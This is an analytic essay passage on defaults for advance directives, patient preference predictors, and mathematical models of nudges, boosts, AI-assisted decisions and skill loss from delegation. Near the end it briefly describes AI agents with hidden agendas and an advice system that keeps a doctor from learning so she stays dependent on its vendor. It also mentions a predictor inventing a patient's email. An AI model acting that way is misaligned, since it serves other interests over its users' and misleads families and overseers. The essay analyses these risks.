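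The defaults did not change what happened to patients in the larger trial. *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020) reports that Halpern had expected a comfort default to improve quality of life and reduce costs, but neither changed. Patients given either form also spent about the same number of days alive and out of hospital. This may be partly because the default changed few directives. Counting people who never returned a form, 33.9% of those with the comfort default chose comfort, compared with 22.0% of those with the life-extending default. The difference is about one patient in eight, so even a large effect on those patients' care could have been hard to detect.

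A patient who leaves the form blank still gets a default, because hospitals tend to prolong life unless someone objects. Making comfort care the preset choice would correct this for many Americans, but it would suit fewer of the patients in the Chinese trial. A smart default, set separately for each patient, would require predicting what that patient wants.

### Predictions by relatives and computers

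At present, a relative usually makes this prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites the standard review, by Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), which found that relatives are right about 68% of the time. In Halpern's smaller trial, guessing "comfort" for every patient whose form had no default would have been right 61% of the time. Many relatives also find it very stressful to make a life-or-death decision with so little information.

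The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* to help them. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would work in three steps:

1. Researchers ask a large number of people what they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as their age, education and religion.
2. A statistical model estimates how these facts relate to the answers.
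3. When a patient can't speak, the hospital enters the same facts about her and gets a probability for each treatment.

Such a predictor's accuracy is limited by how much similar people agree about treatment. If 70% of people with the patient's characteristics would refuse a ventilator, predicting refusal for all of them will be right 70% of the time. Surveying more people with those characteristics won't improve that accuracy.

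Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working patient preference predictor, using survey data from 1,811 Swiss people. It predicted whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Even a simple model that used only demographics predicted better than people's partners did. This is encouraging, but how good 70.6% is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, answering "yes" for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

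Earp, Rid, Wendler and others had already proposed a *personalised* predictor in 2024. It would be a language model trained further on a person's own emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. It would predict which treatment she would want, and estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family involved.

Early tests have mostly used simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed 28 of each simulated patient's choices between cancer treatments to GPT-4, which predicted further choices with about 70% accuracy. In the same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), GPT-4 predicted which donor kidney simulated patients would accept. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% after one earlier choice to 80.0% after five. GPT-4 is well behind current models, so newer ones may do better.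 But a statistical model generated the choices, and real patients may be less consistent.

The National University of Singapore medical school's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. If people see the prototype's suggestion before they answer, their agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of an answer they gave without seeing it.

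Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by a study in which language models used long interviews with 1,052 people to answer survey questions on their behalf. They suggest that accuracy close to the study's 85% would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% is the models' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for instance, the models' accuracy would be 0.85 × 80%, or 68%. That would be no higher than the figure for relatives, though the questions were different.

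Better models would not remove every source of error. If a quarter to a third of patients answer according to how the form is set up, those patients may have no earlier preference for a model to predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

### The case for using a predictor

Rid and Wendler argue that an accurate predictor would let more patients get the treatment they would have chosen and ease the burden on their relatives. Wendler described to the journalist Kusterbeck how this might work with dialysis. The doctor would tell the family that the predictor suggests the patient would refuse it, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the family has reason to think otherwise. The prediction would then be a default, which a relative who had discussed dialysis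 with the patient could overrule.

Earp and colleagues add that a predictor only as accurate as relatives would still help doctors treating patients who have no relative or friend to speak for them.

One objection is that a personalised predictor may need private messages that the patient never meant anyone else to read. Ideally, she would give permission while she still could. If she had not, Earp and colleagues would either let a relative consent or limit the model to public material. They also suggest running the model on the hospital's own computers. That would keep the messages from an outside company, but a relative might still learn something she had kept from the family.

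Another objection is that accuracy is not enough, because a decision made for someone should rest on her own reasons. If most women of S's age would refuse artificial feeding, that may be good evidence about S, but it would not have been her reason for refusing. Evidence about other people may also reflect unfair treatment. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to have an order not to resuscitate, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that learned from these orders could predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation partly because other patients didn't trust their hospitals.

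The personalised version is meant to answer this objection by using the patient's own writing. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor citing an email in which a man called John, whose friend's father was unable to communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to live that way. They also argue that a family can respect a patient's wishes without knowing the reasons for them.

The email, if it exists, is a good reason to follow John's wishes, but once the family has read it, the prediction adds little. The family could be badly misled if the model made the email up. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes using AI to find the patient's own statements instead. That seems the better place to start, because the family and doctors can check them. A prediction would still be useful for patients who left no relevant statements.

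It is also unclear whether the predictor should follow a patient's stated choices or her deeper values. Suppose a patient always refused injections because she was terrified of needles, although she badly wanted to live. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should follow her deeper values and recommend a drip if she needs one to survive. This is sensible, but it means the accuracy tests don't quite measure the right thing, since they check whether a model predicts what people say they would choose.

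Earp and colleagues would leave responsibility for mistakes with the relatives and doctors and treat the prediction as one piece of evidence. Critics reply that an exhausted family may find it hard to reject a numerical prediction. The experiments in which radiologists accepted false AI suggestions give this objection some support. If relatives nearly always defer to the prediction, they will be blamed for a decision that the computer in effect made.

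Mistakes are also hard to discover because a patient who dies can't say the prediction was wrong. Hospitals could record predictions for patients who later recover and ask them what they would have wanted, though the illness may have changed their minds.

### When someone else makes the right choice

Suppose a predictor were always right about what a patient would choose. It might still be wrong to use it instead of asking her.

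If a patient can still decide, asking her gives her a chance to work out what she wants, which matters if she has no settled preference yet. She can also discuss the choice with her family and change it later. Daus (2025) argues in *Personalised patient preference predictors, being-towards-death, and human autonomy* that writing an advance directive has value because it makes people face their own death. A perfect prediction would give her the right treatment but none of these benefits.

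An unconscious patient has already lost the chance to decide, whether the decision now falls to her husband, a doctor or a computer. Other people can still respect what she wanted, including how she wanted them to decide. The autonomy objection to predictors is therefore strongest when the patient can still speak for herself, but predictors are mainly meant for patients who can't.

People also lose more by handing over some choices than others. Many care a great deal about choosing how they spend their last months, while few care about choosing their own electricity tariff as long as it is cheap. This argument from autonomy applies only to decisions about one's own life. A judge can't appeal to her own autonomy to justify overruling a better prediction about a defendant, though there may be other reasons for her to have the final say.

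Patients can exercise autonomy by delegating decisions. A woman who gives her sister power of attorney may know that her sister will sometimes guess wrong, and still prefer her to a more accurate stranger or computer. Overruling the sister because a predictor is more accurate would then go against the patient's decision. Likewise, if a patient has asked for a predictor and knows how it works, following it respects her choice.

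Diaz Milian (2025) suggests making this consent more meaningful by using the predictor to help people write a living will while they can still check its predictions about them, which would make it a kind of decision aid. A computer-written draft is also a set of preset choices, though, and Halpern's trials suggest that some people would sign it regardless of its contents. Asking for their own answers before showing them the draft should reduce this problem.

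People may also want to delegate some parts of the decision and keep others. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to represent them in planning their care. The researchers sorted the features participants asked for by how much the agent would do on its own and how much control the person would keep. The two can vary separately. For example, an agent might speak for a patient without further instructions, but only about treatments she had listed.

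### What people say they would accept

Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, report that Wendler and colleagues surveyed 1,169 people. When asked to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to decide, 78.9% wanted doctors to use a predictor as part of the process and 15.2% did not. Of 26 people interviewed who had made such decisions for someone else, 21 were in favour. Some participants worried that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment.

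Support is much weaker for letting a computer decide alone. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, members of American patient councils rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 4.29 to AI having a role in healthcare but 1.38 to letting it make treatment decisions on its own. Only 21 members took part, nearly all white and most with a university degree. German doctors surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) also had doubts about predictors. According to Earp and colleagues, the doctors worried that AI could not explain its predictions and would overlook each patient's individuality, though they also thought it might be more objective.

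Sunstein (2016) found that Americans often preferred nudges that inform people, which overlap with short-term boosts, to nudges that work without people noticing. Many changed their minds when he told them to assume that the less visible nudges worked much better. In Halpern's smaller trial, patients in all three groups rated their satisfaction with planning their care above 4.5 out of 5 two months after learning about the defaults. They were rating the planning as a whole, so this doesn't show that they approved of the defaults.

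These surveys are not enough to decide what to do for a particular patient, since a hospital that used a predictor for everyone would go against the wishes of roughly one person in seven. Directives could ask people whether they want a predictor used, which records it may use, and who should decide if a relative disagrees with it. These questions should not have preset answers, because preset answers easily sway people.

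## Rules and models for choosing between the routes

A regulator or hospital usually has to choose a route before anyone has tested it on the decision in question. Some researchers have written rules of thumb for this choice, and others have built mathematical models of it. The rules mostly compare boosts with nudges, while some of the models cover computers that advise people or do their work.

### Hertwig's rules

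In *When to Consider Boosting* (2017), Hertwig sets out conditions under which policymakers should prefer a boost to a nudge, or the reverse. Four of them matter most for the cases here:

- If people lack the ability or motivation to learn a new skill, a nudge will probably work better.
- If the policymaker is unsure what people want, or people want different things, a boost is less likely to lead them astray.
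- If the policymaker may not have people's interests at heart, or lets companies design harmful choice architecture, a boost is safer.
- If the aim is a change that lasts and carries over to other situations, a boost is preferable.

The first rule fits retirement saving, where automatic enrolment reaches people who would never take a course. It works less well when people have to make an effort to reach the goal. The Tennessee pupils, for example, rarely wrote to their AI tutor even when it opened automatically.

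End-of-life care supports the second rule, since patients disagree about comfort care and any single default will be wrong for many of them. But differences between people matter less if the policymaker can observe them and set a smart default, as with the two neighbours' electricity tariffs.

The third rule leaves out enforcement, which is an alternative to both boosting and nudging when a company has designed the harmful choice. Charles Schwab's clients might have benefited from a lesson on what holding cash costs, but the regulator also acted against the company directly.

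The fourth rule has the weakest support. About half of the electricity saving from the Home Energy Report persisted in the building after the letters stopped, while a lesson in lateral reading had no clear effect two weeks later. Some boosts last, such as the training in natural frequencies, but a policymaker can't assume that an intervention's effects will last just because its designers intended them to.

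### What has to be true for a policy to work

In *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018) first ask by what mechanism a policy should change behaviour, and which conditions must hold in a particular setting for that mechanism to work.

For nudges that exploit a bias, such as defaults, Hertwig and Ryall (2020), in *Nudge versus Boost: Agency Dynamics under Libertarian Paternalism*, list five such conditions, adapted from Riccardo Rebonato. People must have a bias in the decision in question, and it must harm them. The policymaker must be able to use that bias, or another one, to prevent the harm. She must also know what people want, and the nudge must serve it. Boosts need less knowledge of people's goals but more effort from them. Applied to both policies, the framework gives roughly this list:

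| | A default or similar nudge needs | A boost needs |
|---|---|---|
| People's abilities | A predictable bias in this decision | The ability to learn the skill and use it |
| People's motives | No strong wish to choose something else | Enough interest to spend time learning |
| People's goals | Goals that most people share, or an easy way out for the rest | Goals of their own, which may differ |
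| The policymaker's knowledge | What people want, and which design will lead them there | Which skill people lack, and how to teach it |
| The policymaker's intentions | A wish to serve people's goals | A willingness to let them choose otherwise |

The mechanism matters in the trial of posters on hospital wards, for example, because the two posters addressed different obstacles. A hospital would need to know what was stopping its nurses before choosing one.

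The condition about goals also explains why a default can suit one population but not another. Most Chinese cancer patients rejected a comfort-care default that suited many American patients. The Dominican shopkeepers were evidently willing to learn, but the accounting course seems to have been too demanding for them, unlike the rules of thumb.

However, a default and a course can both meet all their conditions in the same setting. Under the framework, either could then work, but a policymaker still has to compare their results and costs.

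### A policymaker who benefits from people's mistakes

Hertwig and Ryall examine the condition about intentions with *game theory*, the mathematics of how people act when the result depends on each other's choices. Their game has two players, a policymaker and a person with a bias. Each round goes as follows:

1. Chance settles which of two actions is best for the person and which one the policymaker would prefer. It also settles the *context*, meaning what the situation looks like, such as a test result or the layout of a cafeteria.
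2. The policymaker sees the context and knows how the person will misread it, but doesn't know for certain which action is best for him. She can do nothing, nudge him by changing how the context looks, or boost him.
3. The person chooses an action, based on what he sees and believes.
4. Each player gains a point if the action is the one that suits them, and loses a point if it isn't.

A boost is free, always works and permanently removes the bias. Afterwards the person judges the probabilities correctly, and nudges no longer affect him. Without a boost, he never corrects his beliefs, however often things go badly.

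Hertwig and Ryall assumed that boosts are free and perfect because a policymaker who turns down such a boost will be even less willing to pay for a flawed one.

In one example, a man needs a light meal on 80% of days. He chooses between a normal cafeteria and one that displays healthy food prominently, and he eats whatever the layout encourages. He thinks his choice of cafeteria gets him the right meal 90% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. If the policymaker makes every cafeteria look like the healthy one, the man always eats lightly, which is right for him 80% of the time. A boost achieves the same 80% by teaching him that a light meal is usually the better choice.

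If he instead believes that he is very active and needs a large meal on most days, he orders one however the food is arranged, and is right only 20% of the time. A boost still makes him right 80% of the time. A policymaker who shares the man's goals should therefore always be happy to boost, although a nudge works equally well if the man responds to it.

The result changes when the game repeats and the two players sometimes want different things. Suppose they agree in nine decisions out of ten, disagree in the tenth, and nudges always work. A policymaker who keeps nudging gets her way every time and scores 10. If she boosts, the person chooses for himself each time, so she gains nine points, loses one, and scores 8. The gap shrinks as disagreements become rarer but never disappears, so she never boosts.

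The main result of the model is that being able to nudge later is valuable to a policymaker, even in rounds where a boost now would leave both players at least as well off. If she nudges today, she can still nudge or boost tomorrow, but once she boosts, she can no longer nudge.

A policymaker may boost if nudges don't work in the decisions where she and the person deciding agree, because a boost is then the only way to get the action they both want. But she has to weigh this against the later nudges she will lose. Surprisingly, an impatient policymaker is more likely to boost, since she cares less about what happens later. For example, if a politician expects to leave office soon, her successor would be the one dealing with better-informed voters.

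Hertwig and Ryall illustrate the conflict with an elderly man who has either colitis (inflammation of the bowel) or bowel cancer. His chance of cancer is 5%, and his test correctly identifies either disease 90% of the time. Even if the test indicates cancer, his chance of having cancer is only about 32%. He wants conventional treatment for cancer but natural remedies for colitis. The policymaker wants him to take an effective drug for colitis and considers cancer treatment at his age poor value.

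| What the policymaker does | How often the man gets the treatment he would want |
|---|---|
| Nudges him whenever it suits her | 10% |
| Nothing | 90% |
| Boosts him | 95% |

They then assume that nudges fail when the test indicates cancer, because the man is too frightened to be talked out of treatment. By their formula, the policymaker would boost him only if she gave the next decision at most 2% of the current one's weight. The formula seems to count the current decision too little. Correcting this raises the limit to about 11%, still far below the 50% they treat as the minimum, so their conclusion stands.

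The man reaches the 95% for boosting by choosing natural remedies even after a positive test, so the figure is not reassuring about his health. He chooses them because the model scores a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary treatment, and few patients would agree with that scoring.

Voters could in principle discipline such a policymaker. Hertwig and Ryall add a three-round term, after which she receives a reward, such as re-election, if the person has had at least as many good results as bad ones or if she boosted him early enough. Suppose that a nudge gains her 0.6 points on average, a boost loses her 0.6, and a nudge against the person's interests still turns out well for him 20% of the time. If his record is level going into the last round, boosting instead of nudging leaves her 1.2 points worse off but raises her chance of re-election from 20% to 100%, so she will boost if re-election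 is worth at least 1.5 points to her. But she never boosts in the first round, and boosts in the second only after a bad result, so the threat of losing office protects people only once things have started to go wrong.

Any of this can happen even if the policymaker isn't selfish. She may sincerely think the man's preferences are bad for him, or she may have a bias of her own. If she makes the same mistake he does, she won't see anything to correct.

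The weakest assumption is that a boost stops nudges from working. This is plausible when the boost teaches someone to stop misreading test results, but less so for defaults, which also work by saving people effort. Doctors know far more about opioids than most people, yet the preset number of tablets still changed how many they prescribed. Someone who fully understands pensions may stay on the default contribution rate for years because she never gets round to changing it.

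The cases also don't show that governments hold back education to keep people easy to steer. A simpler reason to prefer a default to a course is that financial education has had small effects and takes up everyone's time. The model is more useful as a warning about who should control nudges than as an explanation of why governments use them.

### Letting a doctor learn from mistakes

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, ask a similar question about a computer with no interests of its own. The computer selects which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor uses the results to predict a patient's risk. It could select the most informative tests or those the doctor already knows how to read. Designers of weather apps face the same choice. Many apps show humidity, which people are used to, although the dew point is a better guide to how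 uncomfortable the air feels.

In the model, each test result affects the true risk by a certain weight. The doctor has her own idea of the weights, which may be wrong. If she doesn't see a test, she assumes an average result. Her average squared error is then:

error = sum of (true weight)² over the tests she doesn't see + sum of (true weight − her weight)² over the tests she sees

This assumes that she knows the average risk. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

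| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if she doesn't see it | Error if she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so much that seeing it makes her prediction worse. A test with a positive true weight immediately improves her prediction only if the weight she gives it is above zero and less than twice the true weight. For a single patient, the computer should therefore show her only tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for showing all three.

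Now suppose she learns the true weight of any test after using it once. If she sees all three tests, she makes no errors from the second patient on. If she sees only tests 2 and 3, she never learns test 1's weight, and her error stays at 0.09.

| Patient | Error with all tests | Running total | Error with tests 2 and 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
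| Second | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |

If every patient counts equally, teaching her to read test 1 has the lower total error from the third patient on. This result depends on how fast she learns and how much the future counts. In the model, the computer can give each patient a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, called its *patience*. For an endless series of patients, the same arithmetic gives:

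| Share of the doctor's mistake that remains after each use of a test | Teaching wins, with equal weights, from patient | Patience needed for teaching to win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.64 |
| Half | 4 | 0.70 |
| Nine tenths | 14 | 0.90 |

Noti and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A more patient computer, or one with a faster learner, selects tests that are at least as informative, and a patient enough computer always selects the most informative ones. Patience can also stand for the chance that the doctor will use the same system for another patient. Teaching is therefore worth less if the doctor may leave next week, and in an emergency it makes sense to rely on what the doctor already knows.

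They also prove that the computer never gains by changing its selection over time, so it should show test 1 from the start or not at all. In the model, learning one test doesn't make the next one easier, so the computer gains nothing by starting with easy material and moving on later, as teachers usually do and as the tutor for choosing projects did.

The calculation requires an estimate of what the doctor believes. If the estimate is wrong, the computer may select the wrong tests to show her, but this does little harm when two tests are about equally useful to her.

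The doctor in this model eventually learns the true weights if she sees a test often enough. That is plausible for a radiologist who later finds out which women had cancer, but less so for a bail judge. A computer could draw judges' attention to whether a defendant can afford bail, which the best judges consider, but judges would never learn how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. Without such feedback, the error of 0.2525 might persist.

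The total also doesn't show that the first patient gets a worse prediction so that later patients get better ones. Practice on old cases would avoid this.

Finally, the computer in the example has all the true weights, so it would make no errors if it predicted the risk itself. The model shows how to help a doctor who has to make the final judgment, but it doesn't show that a doctor should be the one to make it.

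### When skill and reliance change together

Two models from 2026 look further ahead, to what happens when people decide for themselves how much to use AI. In the model of Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a person does many similar tasks and delegates some of them. Let s be her skill, a the AI's skill and p the share of tasks she delegates, each between 0 and 1. Over time, skill and delegation change like this:

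rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s]

rate of change of p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The first equation sets what she learns from the tasks she does herself against what she forgets on the tasks she delegates, where d is how fast she forgets. In the second equation, she delegates more when the AI's average error is smaller than hers and less when it is larger, and k is how quickly she adjusts.

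Suppose a worker and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and d is 2. If she delegates 20% of her tasks, the bracket in the first equation is 0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Her skill rises above the AI's, so she delegates less and gets more practice. If she delegates 50%, the bracket is −0.25. Her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates more and gets even less practice.

For this worker, the tipping point is delegating a third of her tasks. If she starts below it, she ends up fully skilled and delegates nothing, and if she starts above it, she ends up with no skill and delegates everything. Two colleagues with the same skill and software can therefore end up at opposite extremes because one initially used the software a little more.

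Better AI makes dependence more likely, because a person has to be more skilled before doing the work herself looks worthwhile. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even a worker who matches it becomes dependent once she delegates more than 11% of her tasks. Beginners are at greater risk than experts for the same reason.

If an employer instead fixes the share of delegated tasks at 20%, everyone's skill settles at 0.67, wherever it started. The two opposite outcomes therefore come from people responding to the AI's current results without allowing for how delegating affects their skill, not from forgetting alone.

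Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a worker who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than she would have without it, though it may help her for a long time first. This result depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI, but many people never get that good. Most of the judges who overruled a risk score predicted worse than it did, despite their experience. If practice raises a worker's skill only to 0.7 and the AI's is 0.9, delegating may leave her without skill but still with better results.

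Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a similar model on three assumptions: learning takes practice, it takes some existing skill, and people forget what they don't use. They also include social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do. In a simulation of 100 people, skill held up until the AI reached about 85% of full capability, and then collapsed:

| AI capability | People's remaining capability |
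|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 under different settings. It also depends on chance events in the simulation, which push some people over the tipping point. In the equations without chance, being fully skilled remains a stable outcome until the AI's capability reaches 1.

With AI capability at 0.90, compulsory practice in which people did 20% of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but makes the result sound better than it is, since people still end up at less than a third of full capability. Raising compulsory practice to 40% of tasks brought them just above half.

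The evidence for this model is thin. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting separately in each of four areas, including maths among the Turkish students and colonoscopy in Poland. Each rate was fitted to a single observed decline, so the model was bound to match those declines. Some of them may not be real losses of skill, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests.

They also fitted the model to maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. Many other things changed in those countries' schools over the same years. Because they took delegation from the data, the fit tests only how skill changes, not whether skill and delegation affect each other. They say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not yet the threshold or the two stable outcomes.

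In both models, people with almost no skill also learn extremely slowly, which helps trap them in dependence. In reality, beginners often improve fastest, and a society that stops practising a skill may still have textbooks and teachers. Park and colleagues suggest that recovery could take centuries after a decade of delegation, but in their calculations the time depends heavily on how easily people can relearn from nothing, a number they had to assume.

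The assumption that delegating only erodes skill doesn't fit every case either. The customer-support agents, for example, seem to have learned from AI suggestions. In one version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, people learn from the AI's work while they delegate. They can still become dependent, but they keep some skill. If they learn from the AI as fast as they forget, they end up with half the AI's skill instead of none.

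Park and colleagues used two skills to test the common objection that people can spend the time AI saves them getting better at something else. Moving the saved time to the second skill raised total capability slightly while the AI was good only at the first, but both skills collapsed once the AI was good at both.

### Costs and interests outside the models

None of these models includes the full cost of teaching a population. Hertwig and Ryall assume boosts are free, and Noti and colleagues count only a learner's errors, not her time. In a hypothetical country with 10 million households, giving one person in each an hour's lesson on electricity tariffs costs £120 million if an hour of people's time is worth £12. If one household in ten uses the lesson to save £100 a year, the gain is £100 million a year. The lesson pays for itself in the second year if people remember it, but not if they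 forget it within months.

These models are also hard to apply to AI that keeps improving. Noti and colleagues assume that the computer's knowledge stays the same, and Park and colleagues fix the AI's capability in each simulation. Huang and Vishnoi find that, as AI improves, delegating becomes attractive to increasingly skilled people. In their main model, the worker with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of her tasks is safe with an AI also at 0.5. If a new version reached 0.8 before her skill had changed, delegating the same 20% would put her on the path to dependence. At the limit, a perfect AI makes everyone dependent but also does all the delegated work perfectly.

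The models of AI use also assume that the computer puts its user's aims first. In economics, the *principal-agent problem* is the risk that someone who acts for you will put their own aims first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified goal can have the same effect, and that future agents may act for other people or companies.

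They also list features of a task to consider before delegating it. These include how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can check the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how far success is a matter of preference. The last three separate the cases fairly well:

| Decision | Can anyone check it? | Can anyone undo it? | Is it a matter of preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tariff | Yes, with a little arithmetic | Usually | Hardly |
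| Pension fund | Only after many years | The saver can switch, but can't recover losses | Partly, because people differ in how much risk they accept |
| Mammogram | Usually within a few years | Not if a missed cancer has spread | No |
| Pretrial release | Only for people the judge released | Nobody can give back days in jail | Partly, because someone has to weigh detention against crime |
| Ventilator | Often never | Not if the patient has died | Mostly |

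Mammograms don't fit this list neatly. Missing a cancer is serious and may be irreversible, yet the evidence for giving AI part of the work is unusually good because researchers could check the results of thousands of readings in a trial. Being able to measure the system's error rate seems to matter more than being able to check a single decision before acting on it.

A company that sells AI advice may have the same reason as the policymaker in Hertwig and Ryall's game to avoid teaching people. If it charges for each use, it earns less from a doctor who learns to read test 1 herself. The company could keep showing her tests 2 and 3 and truthfully report that her predictions are better with its software than without it. To find out what she might have learned, the hospital would have to compare her with doctors who had practised on all three tests.
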